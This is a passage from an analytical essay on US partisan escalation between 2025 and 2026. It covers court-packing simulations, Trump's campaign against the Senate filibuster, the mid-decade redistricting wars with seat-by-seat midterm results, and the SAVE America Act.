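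The conditions for packing were uncommon. In the median result, the parties expanded the Court only seven more times in the century. It had 23 justices after 50 years and 39 after 100, and in a tenth of the runs it had more than about 60. Going from 13 seats to 39 in seven expansions requires adding three or four seats each time. Two are enough to reverse a majority of one, so the extra seats probably reflect vacancies that change the balance between expansions.

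A later version, *The Endgame of Court-Packing* (Chilton, Epps and colleagues, 2023), uses an agent-based model, in which simulated presidents, Congresses and justices each follow their own rules of behavior, and also estimates which party gains. The party that starts the cycle controls the Court for 55 of the next 100 years, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the legal news site Above the Law (2023), which compares this with 29 years if nobody packs. In 90 percent of the simulations, that party controls the Court for between 36 and 73 years. The Court grows to 37 seats, with a range from 23 to 61.

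Most of the advantage comes early, and Chilton and colleagues expect only modest growth in the period that the politicians who start the cycle are likely to care about. This weakens the argument by Gretchen Helmke and her colleagues that fear of retaliation restrains a party. If the simulation is right, retaliation over the Court is slow and leaves the party that acted first better off than if it had kept the rules. Balls & Strikes quickly drew that conclusion and presented the study as a reason for Democrats to act.

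Above the Law, which is no less critical of the present Court, treats the same numbers as a reason not to pack it. It argues that a year of control is worth different amounts to the two parties. Conservatives can wait out a few years in the minority and then resume, while liberals need long unbroken periods, because environmental rules that change every four years are little better than none. The claim about conservatives is doubtful, since businesses also dislike rules that keep changing, but it is fair to say that fifty-five years of control split into short periods may be worth less than the total suggests.

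The model also leaves out the most serious drawback of packing. It counts seats on the assumption that everyone will obey the Court, whatever its size and however its majority came about. Poland's experience makes that assumption doubtful. A Court that changed sides whenever the Senate did might lose the power that made it worth capturing. Voters in the model also never punish a party for packing. In an April 2021 survey by Sen and two colleagues, 32 percent of Americans supported expanding the Court and 42 percent opposed it, so packing would carry some electoral risk, though perhaps not enough to stop a party with a large majority.

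In *The Unfortunate Necessity of Court Packing to Stop America's Authoritarian Drift* (2026), Andy Craig tried to justify packing the Court first while accepting nearly every objection to it. He agrees that packing invites retaliation, and calls retaliation certain unless some wider settlement follows. But he argues that packing is necessary. He imagines the Court declaring Catholicism the national religion and 34 senators refusing to remove the justices responsible. Nobody thinks the country would have to submit, he argues, so some conduct must justify changing the Court's membership, and the dispute is only about where the line lies.

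He thinks the present Court has crossed it, chiefly through the 2024 ruling that gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution and a 2026 ruling that weakened the Voting Rights Act. He cites as precedent 1866, when Congress shrank the Court to deny appointments to Andrew Johnson, a president hostile to the rights of freed slaves. He thinks the Court had done nothing to deserve such treatment in 1937.

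The hypothetical shows that "never" is the wrong answer, but it doesn't help much with the real decision, because a party that wants the Court can always claim that the line has been crossed. Republicans could have made a similar argument about the abortion rulings of the 1970s. Craig tries to solve this problem by tying the new seats to a constitutional amendment that would fix the Court at nine justices with limited terms. But an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so Republicans would have to support it just after losing the Court.

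### "The last Republican President"

Adding justices or admitting states takes only an ordinary law, but a Senate minority can block such a law with a filibuster, so American arguments about acting before the other party does have centered on the filibuster. Trump first asked Senate Republicans to abolish it in July 2017. In January 2022, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, forced a vote on an exception for voting rights bills. Forty-eight of the 50 Democrats supported him, but Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided with the Republicans.

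Trump returned to the subject during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, telling Republican senators that ending the filibuster was the way to reopen the government. After Democrats did well in that November's elections, he also argued that ending it would protect against court-packing and a "two-state addition". The shutdown ended with the filibuster still in place.

Trump's demands to end the filibuster grew more urgent in 2026, when Democrats blocked the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that the House had passed in February. In April he wrote that Democrats would end the filibuster "on the first hour of their first day", as Griffing reported in *Trump Demands Senate Republicans Kill the Filibuster*. He told Newsmax that they would then add states and Supreme Court justices, and that he had heard they wanted "up to 21". By June he was predicting that "the Republican Party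 will never win another election", according to IBTimes UK's *I Will Be the Last Republican President*. On 21 September he wrote that if Republicans kept the filibuster he would be "the last Republican President", because Democrats would admit Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., and gain four senators and eight House members. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, printed the post with approval.

Several of his details are wrong. He put the Republican share of the vote at 3 percent in Washington, D.C., and 4 percent in Puerto Rico. In 2024 Trump himself won between 6 and 7 percent in Washington and about a quarter of the vote in Puerto Rico's symbolic presidential ballot. On the same day, Puerto Rico elected a governor who supported him. At their present populations, the two would have about five House members between them. Washington already has three presidential electors.

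The larger claim also fails if taken literally. Four more Democratic senators would have cut the Republican majority of 2025–26 from 53–47 to 53–51, and Trump would still have won the presidency in 2024, when he had 312 electoral votes to Kamala Harris's 226. But in 2018, when Republicans held 51 seats, four more Democratic senators would have given their party control of the chamber. Statehood would therefore have given Democrats a real advantage, but Republicans could still have overcome it by winning a few more races.

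Congress has admitted states with the partisan balance of the Senate in mind before. In 1889 and 1890, after a long Republican push, six western states entered the Union within nine months, and most of their first senators were Republicans. Democrats still won control of the Senate in the 1892 elections.

### How Democrats' statements became evidence

Democrats had backed some of the plans Trump described. The Democratic-controlled House voted in 2020 and 2021 to make Washington, D.C., a state. Also in 2021, Senator Ed Markey and three House Democrats introduced a bill to add four justices to the Supreme Court. Craig lists prominent Democrats who had moved toward expanding the Court by 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, said that everything was on the table. Representative Jamie Raskin advocated four new justices, Senator Adam Schiff was backing an expansion bill, and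 Harris wanted expansion included among the reforms under consideration. No one on the list asked for 21 justices, a number Craig mentions only as a later stage in the spiral that opponents of packing fear.

James Carville, a veteran Democratic strategist, made the most useful remark for Republicans on a podcast in April 2026. He said that when Democrats returned to power, they should grant statehood to Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico and expand the Supreme Court to thirteen justices. Townhall (2026) quoted his advice: "Don't run on it. Don't talk about it. Just do it." The article relied on a hostile summary that added a mass amnesty for immigrants to his proposals. It ended by warning "Look what's coming if we lose" and urging Senate Majority Leader John Thune to end the filibuster.

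Carville held no office, and his advice was meant for Democrats who thought their leaders too timid. But it changed how Republicans could interpret what other Democrats said. If the plan is to do it without talking about it, a Democratic candidate who never mentions court-packing may be following the plan, and even an outright denial proves little. This made the remark more damaging than Markey's bill, which at least let voters judge its supporters by what they said.

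Statements like Carville's make the other side think entrenchment is more likely, and they are easy to make because the speaker bears none of the consequences. Trump's posts had the same effect on Democrats. A Democrat who read that a Republican president wanted to abolish the filibuster at once to pass new voting rules had a new reason to want to abolish it first.

Still, most of the evidence concerned what Democrats would like to do, and in 2022 two of their own senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, had stood in the way. Both had since left the Senate. But Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who had once wanted to end the filibuster, wrote in the summer of 2026 that he now recognized its importance, and he praised Manchin and Sinema as courageous. Anyone predicting that Democrats would act in their first hour had to assume that no other Democratic senators would change their minds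 as he had.

### Why Republican senators kept the rule

Thune repeatedly told Trump's allies that the votes to end the filibuster weren't there. Republicans had 53 seats and a vice president who could break a tie, so four Republican refusals were enough to save it. Trump blamed "a couple of people", but two opponents would have been too few unless other Republicans quietly agreed with them. The Senate held no roll call that would have shown who opposed the change.

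The senators' reasoning makes sense on a simple calculation. Let G be what Republicans would gain by passing their bills with a bare majority, and L what they would lose if Democrats could later do the same. Let p be the probability that Democrats would abolish the filibuster at their first opportunity even if Republicans left it alone. With probability p, then, Republicans suffer the loss anyway. By acting first, they add only (1 − p) × L to their expected losses, so doing it pays if

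G > (1 − p) × L

If L is twice G, acting first is worthwhile when p is above one half. If L is four times G, p must be above three quarters. When p is 1, the right-hand side is zero and any gain is enough, which explains why Trump insisted that Democrats were certain to do it and that it would take them minutes. His argument depended entirely on this forecast, so a senator who put the chance at 50 percent could accept everything else he said and still refuse.

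Senators also had reason to think G was small. Democrats could repeal with 51 votes any law that Republicans passed with 51, so Republican gains might last only until Democrats next held Congress and the presidency. Ending the filibuster would also have made court-packing easier, since Democrats could have added justices without first facing the political backlash for changing the rule themselves. Trump's plan protected the Court only if Democrats were going to end the filibuster anyway, or if the SAVE America Act kept them from winning. He told Newsmax that abolishing the filibuster would lead to "a landslide election victory". Senators who doubted this would have been giving up the filibuster's protection for laws that might last only a few years.

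The two sides also had different time horizons. Trump leaves office in January 2029 and cannot run again, and until then he can veto anything a Democratic Congress passes, so he would have had all of G and almost none of L. Senators serve six-year terms, often several of them, and expected to spend part of that time in the minority. Because the gain came first and the loss later, patience favored restraint here, whereas in the toy model it favored a strike.

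Some of the restraint came from attachment to the Senate itself. Many senators in both parties fear that ending the 60-vote threshold would change the chamber's role, according to News' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026). This fear is hard to separate from self-interest, since the rule gives every senator some power to obstruct. But both motives gave senators reason to keep the threshold, and a president who threatened to expose the holdouts could not change either of them.

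### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026. They took nine Senate seats from Republicans, the most in a midterm since 1958, and will have a 56–44 majority, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, so the result is poor evidence for Trump's claim that Republicans would never win again. It is better evidence against Democrats' fear that the Senate's bias toward rural states had locked them out of a majority, because they won seats in Alaska, Mississippi, Kansas and Texas.

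Because the holdouts kept the filibuster, Republicans can still block most bills with 44 seats. If the holdouts had given Trump what he wanted, only his veto would protect Republicans from a majority of 56, and that protection would end in January 2029.

Pressure to act first now came from the left. On 5 November the progressive group Indivisible sent Senate Democrats a memo that called for "breaking the filibuster on the first day of the new session". Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a more gradual approach in Time, in which Democrats would put popular anti-corruption bills to a vote, let Republicans block them, and then abolish the rule. James Talarico, just before he won his Senate race in Texas, called the filibuster a "Jim Crow relic", referring to its long use against civil rights bills, including the elections bill of 1890.

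Republicans could still act because the outgoing Congress keeps its full powers until 3 January 2027 (The Indian Express, 2026), much like the Federalists in February 1801. Just the News' *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster* (2026) suggested that Democrats' refusal to answer questions about the rule might give Republicans a reason to scrap it themselves within two months. This treated Democrats' silence as evidence of their plans, as Carville's advice implied it should be.

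The election strengthened the case for ending the filibuster in one way. Republicans now knew they were about to lose their majority, and any law they passed in December would last until at least 2029 because Trump could veto its repeal. But they would have entered the minority without their main defense. Thune still lacked the votes, and the 11 December deadline for funding the government left little time for anything else. Republicans had not ended the filibuster by the start of December.

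Schumer would not commit either way. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected him as leader by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who called the filibuster antidemocratic and wanted to abolish it. But Van Hollen did not advocate doing so on the first day. According to Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, he told colleagues that they should first look for four Republican votes, and should discuss how much obstruction would justify a change. Andy Kim of New Jersey called a rule change "a double-edged sword". According to Smith and Worcester (2026), in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*, Schumer said that Democrats would act without Republicans if they had to, and named reconciliation, the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, as one way to do it.

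Trump's veto removes most of Democrats' incentive to end the filibuster for now. If they ended it in January 2027, they would still need his signature to add a state or a justice, so they would suffer the full political damage and gain very little. A pending proposal by the Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Steve Daines would keep the 60-vote threshold while speeding up other business, but it needs 67 votes to pass.

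The first fair test of Trump's prediction will come in 2029, if Democrats then hold the presidency and both houses of Congress. They will have to decide whether to do what he said they would do within minutes, knowing that Republicans had the chance to do it first and didn't take it.

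## Partisan gerrymandering and retaliation between states

Redrawing a state's congressional districts is easier than adding states or Supreme Court justices, because it usually takes only a state law. A party can do it wherever it controls the legislature and the governorship, and its opponents can retaliate in the states they control. Between August 2025 and the summer of 2026, the two parties redrew districts in this way on a scale with no modern precedent.

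### How a map turns votes into seats

Mapmakers who want a partisan advantage combine packing and cracking. Packing means crowding the other party's voters into a few districts, which that party wins by far more than it needs. Cracking means spreading its remaining voters so thinly that they fall short everywhere else. In a state with five districts and voters split evenly between two parties, the party drawing the map could pack its opponents into one district until they make up 90 percent of it. The remaining opponents, spread evenly, would make up only 40 percent of each of the other four districts, so the mapmakers' party would win four of the five seats with half of the vote.

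Since 1964 the Supreme Court has required a state's congressional districts to have equal populations, so states must redraw them after each census. No federal law bars them from also redrawing districts between censuses. In the late nineteenth century states often did, and Ohio redrew its map six times between 1878 and 1890. For most of the twentieth century a map lasted until the next census unless a court struck it down.

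The Republican breaches of that custom in the 2000s began in Colorado. In 2003 the party, which had just won the state senate, replaced a court-drawn map, but the state supreme court threw out the replacement because the state constitution allowed only one redistricting per decade. In Texas that year, Democratic legislators fled to Oklahoma and then New Mexico to deny the legislature a quorum. The Republican map passed anyway, and the party went from 15 of the state's 32 seats to 21 at the next election. The Supreme Court struck down one of the Texas districts in 2006 but found nothing in the Constitution that barred mid-decade redistricting. Georgia Republicans redrew their state's map in 2005, and the two Democrats they targeted narrowly won reelection. In each state Republicans could say they were correcting a map that a court or the Democrats had imposed. Some Democrats wanted to retaliate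 by redrawing the maps in Illinois and New Mexico, but neither state did.

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. The case concerned congressional maps from North Carolina and Maryland. A Republican sponsor of the North Carolina map had said he wanted it to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats only because he did not think a map could elect eleven Republicans and two Democrats. In Maryland, Democrats had redrawn a district to unseat its Republican congressman. Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that such maps can produce unjust results, but he found no workable legal standard for deciding how much partisanship is too much. He left the problem to Congress, the states and their courts.

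Elections change state courts too. North Carolina's supreme court struck down a Republican map in 2022, then reversed itself in 2023 after Republicans won a majority of its seats. The legislature drew a new map, and in the 2024 election the state's congressional delegation went from seven Republicans and seven Democrats to ten Republicans and four Democrats.

### Texas moves and California replies

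In the summer of 2025 Republicans held the US House by a handful of seats and faced a midterm the next year. President Trump's political team asked Texas Republicans to redraw their congressional map to gain five seats, and Trump said on television that the party was "entitled to five more seats". Texas Democrats left the state for two weeks, as their predecessors had in 2003. Governor Greg Abbott signed the map on 29 August.

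California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had tried to prevent this by writing to Trump on 11 August that California would redraw its own map if the Republican states went ahead, and would stop if they stopped. The threat was the kind called for by the theory of democracy by deterrence, but it failed. Republicans in Texas and in the House leadership stood to gain, while the seats at risk belonged to California's Republican members of Congress, who had no vote in the Texas legislature. One of them, Kevin Kiley, introduced a bill to ban mid-decade redistricting nationwide, but it did not advance.

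The threat was also slow to carry out and uncertain to succeed, because an independent citizens' commission drew California's maps and only the voters could override it. They did so on 4 November 2025, when about 64 percent approved Proposition 50, which replaced the commission's map with one targeting five Republican seats. The commission is due to resume drawing the maps after the 2030 census.

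### The states that followed and the ones that refused

Missouri Republicans passed a map in September 2025 aimed at a Democratic seat in Kansas City, and North Carolina Republicans passed one in October aimed at a seat in the state's northeast. Ohio's constitution required it to redraw its map, and the new one gave Republicans a better chance at two Democratic seats. In Utah, a court ruling led to a new map with a Democratic district around Salt Lake City. In 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, redrew 20 of the state's 28 districts to target four Democrats, according to The New Republic's *Republicans Tried to Steal House Seats. It Backfired Big Time* (2026).

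Indiana's senate voted 31 to 19 in December 2025 to reject a map that Trump had demanded, although Republicans held 40 of the 50 seats. Twenty-one Republicans voted against it, including Spencer Deery, who cited his conservative principles. Challengers endorsed by Trump defeated several of these senators in the 2026 primaries. Redistricting also failed in other states, according to a June Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Kansas Republicans could not get the two-thirds majority they needed, and South Carolina's senate voted a map down in May. Democratic legislators in Illinois turned down their national party because they feared weakening the representation of Black voters.

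Virginia's Democrats, who held six of the state's eleven seats, tried to respond with a map aimed at winning ten. They needed a constitutional amendment to set aside the state's bipartisan redistricting commission, and voters approved one by three points in April 2026, as Farnsworth recounts in *The Perils of Re-Dedistricting in Virginia*. But a Virginia amendment must pass the legislature in two sessions with an election in between. In May the state supreme court ruled that lawmakers had first passed this one too late for the 2025 election to count, so the new map never took effect.

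Most of the retaliation thus involved bypassing or suspending commissions that Democratic or closely divided states had created to take partisanship out of mapmaking. The proposals differ considerably in their terms. California's suspension has an end date. In Colorado, supporters of a Democratic map tried to set aside the independent commission's work by ballot initiative, but the state supreme court disqualified their initiatives (Wolf 2026, *How the midterms will determine the next phase of the redistricting wars*). New York's legislature has approved an amendment that would authorize mid-decade redistricting, repeal the state's ban on partisan gerrymandering, and make it easier for lawmakers to bypass the commission in future. That amendment is the hardest of these responses to defend as self-protection because it would outlast the emergency Democrats cite to justify it.

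### Louisiana v. Callais

For decades, Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 let minority voters challenge a map that left them less able than others to elect the candidates they wanted. Courts sometimes ordered states to add districts with a Black majority. After losing in court, Louisiana, where about a third of the population is Black, drew a second majority-Black district among its six. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana v. Callais* that this map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, and made violations of the Act harder to prove.

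Together with *Rucho*, the decision gives legislatures a good deal of room to gerrymander. Black voters in the South vote overwhelmingly for Democrats, so a legislature that breaks up a Democratic district there often breaks up a Black one. If it says its reason was partisan, federal courts will not object to that, and opponents now have a harder time proving anything else. The ruling widens the gap that Gretchen Helmke and her colleagues describe between the two parties' legal room to gerrymander.

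Republicans in several states used the opening within weeks. Tennessee split Memphis, a majority-Black city that had long elected a Democrat, among three districts. Alabama and Louisiana each redrew its map to target one Democratic seat. In June, Georgia's Republican leaders declined to redraw the state's map for 2028, although Governor Brian Kemp had called a special session to do so.

The ruling also cast doubt on maps that courts had already corrected. A federal judge had found that Georgia's 2021 maps violated the Act, and the legislature replaced them in 2023. In August 2026 an appeals court told the judge to reconsider in light of *Callais*. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The fight over Georgia’s political maps isn’t over* (2026), election lawyers disagree about which maps the state must use in 2028. The judge paused the lawsuits two days after the midterms because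 Georgia had just elected Democrats as secretary of state and attorney general, who might settle them.

### One midterm or permanent exclusion

Fear of losing power permanently explains little of how this round of redistricting started. Todd Hunter, who sponsored the Texas map, said its goal was to "improve Republican political performance". Ralph Hise, who led the redraw in North Carolina's senate, said the "simple and singular" motive was to gain one more Republican seat. Trump told House Republicans in January 2026 that Democrats would impeach him if Republicans lost the midterms. That fear is real, but it concerns only the last two years of his presidency. His warnings that Republicans would never win again came mostly in his campaign for voter identification and against the filibuster, after Texas had acted.

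Mapmakers' statements about motive need careful reading, because a partisan motive is easier to defend in court than a racial one. A federal court blocked the Texas map in November 2025 as a racial gerrymander, and the Supreme Court then let the state use it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the motive in Texas, as in California, was "partisan advantage pure and simple". Talking only about winning seats therefore helps a sponsor defend the map. But a sponsor who feared permanent Democratic rule could have said so without weakening that defense, since that motive is also partisan. The simplest reading is that Texas Republicans wanted to keep the House in 2026 and had the power to improve their chances.

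Democrats talked about the longer term. Newsom presented Proposition 50 as a defense of the 2028 election, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called redistricting "right for our democracy". Alvin Tillery, a Northwestern University political scientist and Democratic pollster, called the Democrats' maps "defensive measures" in an interview quoted in *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* (Lee, 2026). The sequence of events supports that description for California and Virginia. But the argument also serves the party's interest in gaining five more seats, and a Republican voter in California lost as much representation as a Democratic voter in Memphis did.

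Wisconsin shows that a map can shut a party out for a long time. Republicans drew the state's legislative districts in 2011 and kept their majorities in both chambers in every election until 2023, including years when Democrats won the statewide vote. That year the state supreme court, where liberals had won a majority, struck the maps down, and the Democratic governor and the Republican legislature agreed on a compromise. In 2026 Democrats won the governorship by 54 to 46 percent and the state Assembly by 53 seats to 46. Truthout's *Wisconsin’s Former GOP Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic “Blue Wave”* reports that the Election Law Clinic at Harvard and Law Forward, a Wisconsin group that litigates over voting, applied the same votes to the old map and found that Republicans would have kept the Assembly by 61 seats to 38. Law Forward has an interest in the result, and candidates would have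 campaigned differently in other districts, but a 15-seat gap is too large for different campaigning to explain most of it.

Wisconsin's Democrats overcame the state's gerrymander through its supreme court elections, which are statewide and so cannot be gerrymandered. Mississippi, by contrast, elects its justices from three districts, which its legislature can redraw.

### How many states, how many seats

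Reports differ on how many states were involved, mainly because of Missouri. Wolf, who writes for the Democratic-leaning election site The Downballot, counted seven Republican states that had redrawn to target 15 Democratic seats, which makes nine states with California and Utah. The Associated Press counted ten, and the tenth is almost certainly Missouri. Missouri's legislature adopted a new map, which the state used for its August primary. Courts then ordered the state to use the old map in the November election, when voters also rejected the new one. Whether Missouri counts therefore depends on whether the list includes every state that adopted a new map or only those that elected members of Congress from one.

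The same adjustment explains why Republicans in June thought they could gain at most ten seats on balance. Adding Missouri brings their targets to 16, and subtracting five seats in California and one in Utah leaves ten.

Democrats won the House decisively on 3 November 2026. They have 260 seats in the latest count, after a recount in Minnesota on 3 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans have at least 173 and are favored in both Louisiana districts that hold runoffs on 12 December. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported a net Democratic gain of 45 seats when the count stood at 259, and the Minnesota seat makes it 46.

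| State | Seats the new map targeted | What happened to the party it favored |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | Won 1, lost 2 of its own |
| Florida | 4 | No net gain |
| Ohio | 2 | Won neither, lost 3 of its own |
| North Carolina | 1 | Did not win it, lost 7 of its own |
| Tennessee | 1 | Won it, lost at least 1 of its own |
| Alabama | 1 | Did not win it |
| Louisiana | 1 | Runoff on 12 December |
| California | 5 | Won all 5 |
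| Utah | 1 | Won it |

The maps in California and Utah favored Democrats, and the other maps favored Republicans. In Texas, Republicans gained one redrawn seat near Dallas, and in Tennessee they gained the Memphis seat. These state results come mostly from Farnsworth's account and from a seat-by-seat list in The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?*.

That tally doesn't separate the effect of the new maps from that of the landslide, although it put Democrats ahead and many headlines after the election declared that they had won the redistricting war. A better measure is to compare the results with the seats each party would have won on the old lines. Before the vote, the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai predicted that Republicans would do badly but would do worse without the new maps, according to *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026). *Mid-decade redistricting was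 supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026), published by Votebeat, a nonprofit news site about elections, estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps.

The New York Times reached a similar result. In its analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), the Republican redistricting effort backfired only in North Carolina, and barely there. The Times also estimated that if every state had drawn its map without regard to party, Democrats might have come close to the two-thirds of the House needed to override a veto, with nearly 20 of the extra seats coming from Texas, Florida and Georgia. So gerrymandering protected Republicans in 2026, but most of the protection came from older maps, and it was far from enough to save their majority.

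### Over-reach

A party that draws a map must choose between winning more seats and winning safer ones. Suppose it has 52 percent of the vote in a state with ten districts. Map A gives it six districts at 58 percent and four at 43. Map B gives it eight districts at 54 percent and two at 44, so it wins two more seats with the same voters. If the party then loses five points everywhere, it falls to 53 percent in its six districts under Map A and keeps all of them. Under Map B it falls to 49 percent in its eight districts and wins no seats.

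| Points lost in every district | Seats under map A | Seats under map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Map B is sometimes the better choice. It wins two more seats than map A in any election where the party loses less than four points, and six fewer where it loses between four and eight, so one bad election cancels three ordinary ones. A map that lasts a full decade covers five elections, and if one of them is bad, B finishes two seats ahead. A map drawn in 2025 covers only three, and if one is bad, B finishes two seats behind. The first of those three was a midterm under the mapmakers' own president, when a party should most expect to lose ground. A party that wanted insurance against the 2026 midterms should have drawn something like map A.

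North Carolina came closest to map B. To win the 1st District, Republicans moved some of their voters out of the neighboring 3rd. They failed to take the 1st and lost the 3rd by fewer than 300 votes. This account comes from RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026), a conservative defense of the new maps, so it concedes a point that weakens its own case. (A dummymander is a gerrymander that costs its own party seats.) The state's delegation went from ten Republicans and four Democrats to three Republicans and eleven Democrats. RedState also quotes Rakich's calculation that if Democrats' margins had been five points smaller, a shift of two and a half points of the vote, Republicans would have won ten of the 14 seats again, seven more than they did.

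But the map failed only under a large Democratic win. Rakich's adjusted case corresponds to a nine-point Democratic win in the national vote, which implies that the real margin was about 14. A map that holds up against a nine-point national loss is strong, and the state is due to use it again in 2028 and 2030. The Republicans who drew it may still have judged correctly over three elections, even though they lost badly in the first.

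Texas Republicans made a different error. They gave themselves comfortable margins in most of the targeted districts, based on the 2024 presidential vote, and assumed that Latino voters who had moved to Trump would stay with the party. Adam Kincaid, who drew the map, said afterwards that it would have performed "if existing trends continued", but they did not. According to a Texas Tribune report excerpted in Off the Kuff's *So how did the Republicans’ redistricting effort go?*, the Democrat Leticia Gutierrez won by 15 points in a Houston-area district that Trump had carried by 20, a 35-point shift compared with about 20 points statewide. The example of maps A and B assumes that every district swings equally, and a mapmaker who relies on that assumption can lose seats that looked safe.

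The map worked for Republicans elsewhere in Texas. Democrats won about 53 percent of the House vote but only 14 of the 38 seats, while Republicans won 24 seats with 47 percent. Seven of those Republicans won by less than five points, so a further five-point shift in the margin toward Democrats would have left the party with 17. For anyone worried about lasting exclusion, the 14 seats matter more than the embarrassment over the five targeted seats, because a party that wins a clear majority of the vote and gets 37 percent of the seats has reason to doubt that winning votes is enough.

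Nationally the tilt is much milder. Under the maps used in 2026, Trump would have carried 234 districts in 2024, compared with 230 under the old ones, according to The Downballot's *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*. If districts are lined up from most Democratic to most Republican, his winning margin in the middle one, which decides the majority, rose from 3.1 points to 4.5. He won the national vote by 1.5 points, so Republicans now have a head start of about three points, roughly twice what it was. That doesn't amount to a permanent majority, because Democrats can overcome it in a decent year, though it can lose them the House in a close one.

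### The choices for 2028

Democrats now have more opportunities left to redraw maps than Republicans do. The Downballot calculates that the midterms ended Republicans' power to pass new maps in seven states, including Texas, Georgia and North Carolina. It estimates that Republicans could still redraw maps in at most ten states and Democrats in up to twelve, although Democrats often need voters' consent and Republicans seldom do. Political Wire's *Where the Redistricting Battle Could Go* (2026) quotes an NBC News report that Democrats in Maryland, New York, Virginia and Wisconsin are keeping open the option of redrawing their maps.

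Wisconsin is the state most likely to act. *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Trump carried six of its eight congressional districts in 2024 while winning the state by less than a point, and that the governor-elect, the Democrat David Crowley, has said he would sign a new map. Democrats still won four of the eight seats in November. They have a fair case for correcting the map so that it would split the seats evenly in an even year. Outsiders can check whether a new map goes further than that, since one that would give Democrats six of the eight seats would only reverse the offense.

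In Maryland, where Republicans hold one seat of eight, voters approved an amendment in November that could let Democrats target that seat. A judge threw out an earlier attempt in 2022 as extreme partisan gerrymandering, and the Democratic president of the state senate declined to pursue another before the midterms. New York's amendment must pass the legislature again before it can go to the voters, probably in 2027. Democrats might then target up to three Republican seats, according to Stanton.

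Virginia's Democrats would need to start again, with one vote in the legislature before the 2027 elections, another after them, and then a new referendum. They now hold eight of the eleven seats on the old map, so the ten-to-one plan would gain them two. Farnsworth argues that American politics has no permanent majorities, and that voters who punished Republicans for arrogance in 2026 could do the same to Democrats. The gain looks small for that risk, especially since the first referendum passed by only three points when Democrats were angry and behind.

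Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, said in May that he expected lawmakers to redraw the congressional map before the 2027 elections, and that the tenure of Bennie Thompson, the state's only Democrat in the House, was over. "It is not a question of if, it's a question of when," he said. A legislative committee began planning hearings around the state in August (Vance, *Mississippi lawmakers launch redistricting process after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). On 3 December the legislature approved new districts for the state supreme court. Lawmakers wrote into the bill that they had drawn the lines without reference to race, to maximize the chances of electing Republicans to the officially nonpartisan court (Associated Press, *Mississippi lawmakers approve new state Supreme Court voting districts*, 2026). A federal judge had ruled in 2025 that the existing districts diluted Black votes,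 and Democrats said the new ones could dilute them further.

Mississippi's Republicans face a harder decision on the congressional map. To defeat Thompson, they would have to spread his voters across the state's three other districts, and the state has just elected a Democratic senator. This is the same choice as the one between maps A and B, but with four seats instead of ten.

Several Republicans in other states have lost interest in redrawing maps. Kemp decided after the election not to call Georgia's legislature back to redraw. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, who had supported a new map in 2025, said "you'd have to be an idiot" to think the idea would return in the next session, according to National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026). Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, told Lee that Republicans had already done nearly everything they could, that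 Democrats no longer felt any urgency, and that he expected only marginal changes in 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to be speaker, has promised that the House will pass a national ban on gerrymandering. Shorman notes in *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem's to-do list* that the ban faces a filibuster and Trump's veto.

These are signs of a pause, but weak evidence that either party has returned to the old norm. Republicans in seven states have stopped because they lost the power to continue, and Democrats feel safe because they won by 14 points. A close election in 2028 would remove both reasons, and every map will be open to revision after the 2030 census. The Downballot argues that holding back would be a strategic mistake for Democrats, who cannot count on repeated landslides. It estimates that new maps in the four most likely states would shrink the Republican advantage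 from three points to about 0.3, the smallest for either party since 1980. If Democrats drew those maps and then stopped, retaliation would have produced a nearly neutral House from maps that are each unfair to one party or the other.

Whether Democrats hold back seems to depend on what Republicans do next. The Downballot cites a report by the news network MS NOW that Democrats are "almost certain" to redraw Wisconsin but less likely to go further unless Republicans pass new congressional maps. A new Mississippi map meant to unseat Thompson would meet that condition. It could win Republicans one seat, while Democrats could gain up to four by redrawing Maryland and New York.

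## Fights over who runs elections and who can vote

State and local officials decide who may vote and then count the ballots. A party that distrusts its opponents may fear losing unfairly because ineligible people vote or because officials turn eligible people away. Checks that stop ineligible people from voting usually block some eligible people too, so each party can see the other's safeguards as a plan to steal elections. That suspicion is a strong motive to act first, because waiting for the next election, as losers normally do, makes little sense if the winners will rewrite the rules before then.

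### The SAVE America Act

The House passed the SAVE America Act in February 2026 on a near party-line vote. According to KASU's *Republicans' sweeping election overhaul fails in the Senate* (2026), the bill would have required a document proving citizenship, such as a passport or birth certificate, to register to vote, and photo identification to cast a ballot. It would also have required states to submit their voter lists to a Department of Homeland Security database that has wrongly flagged citizens. It would have taken effect immediately, in the middle of the primaries.

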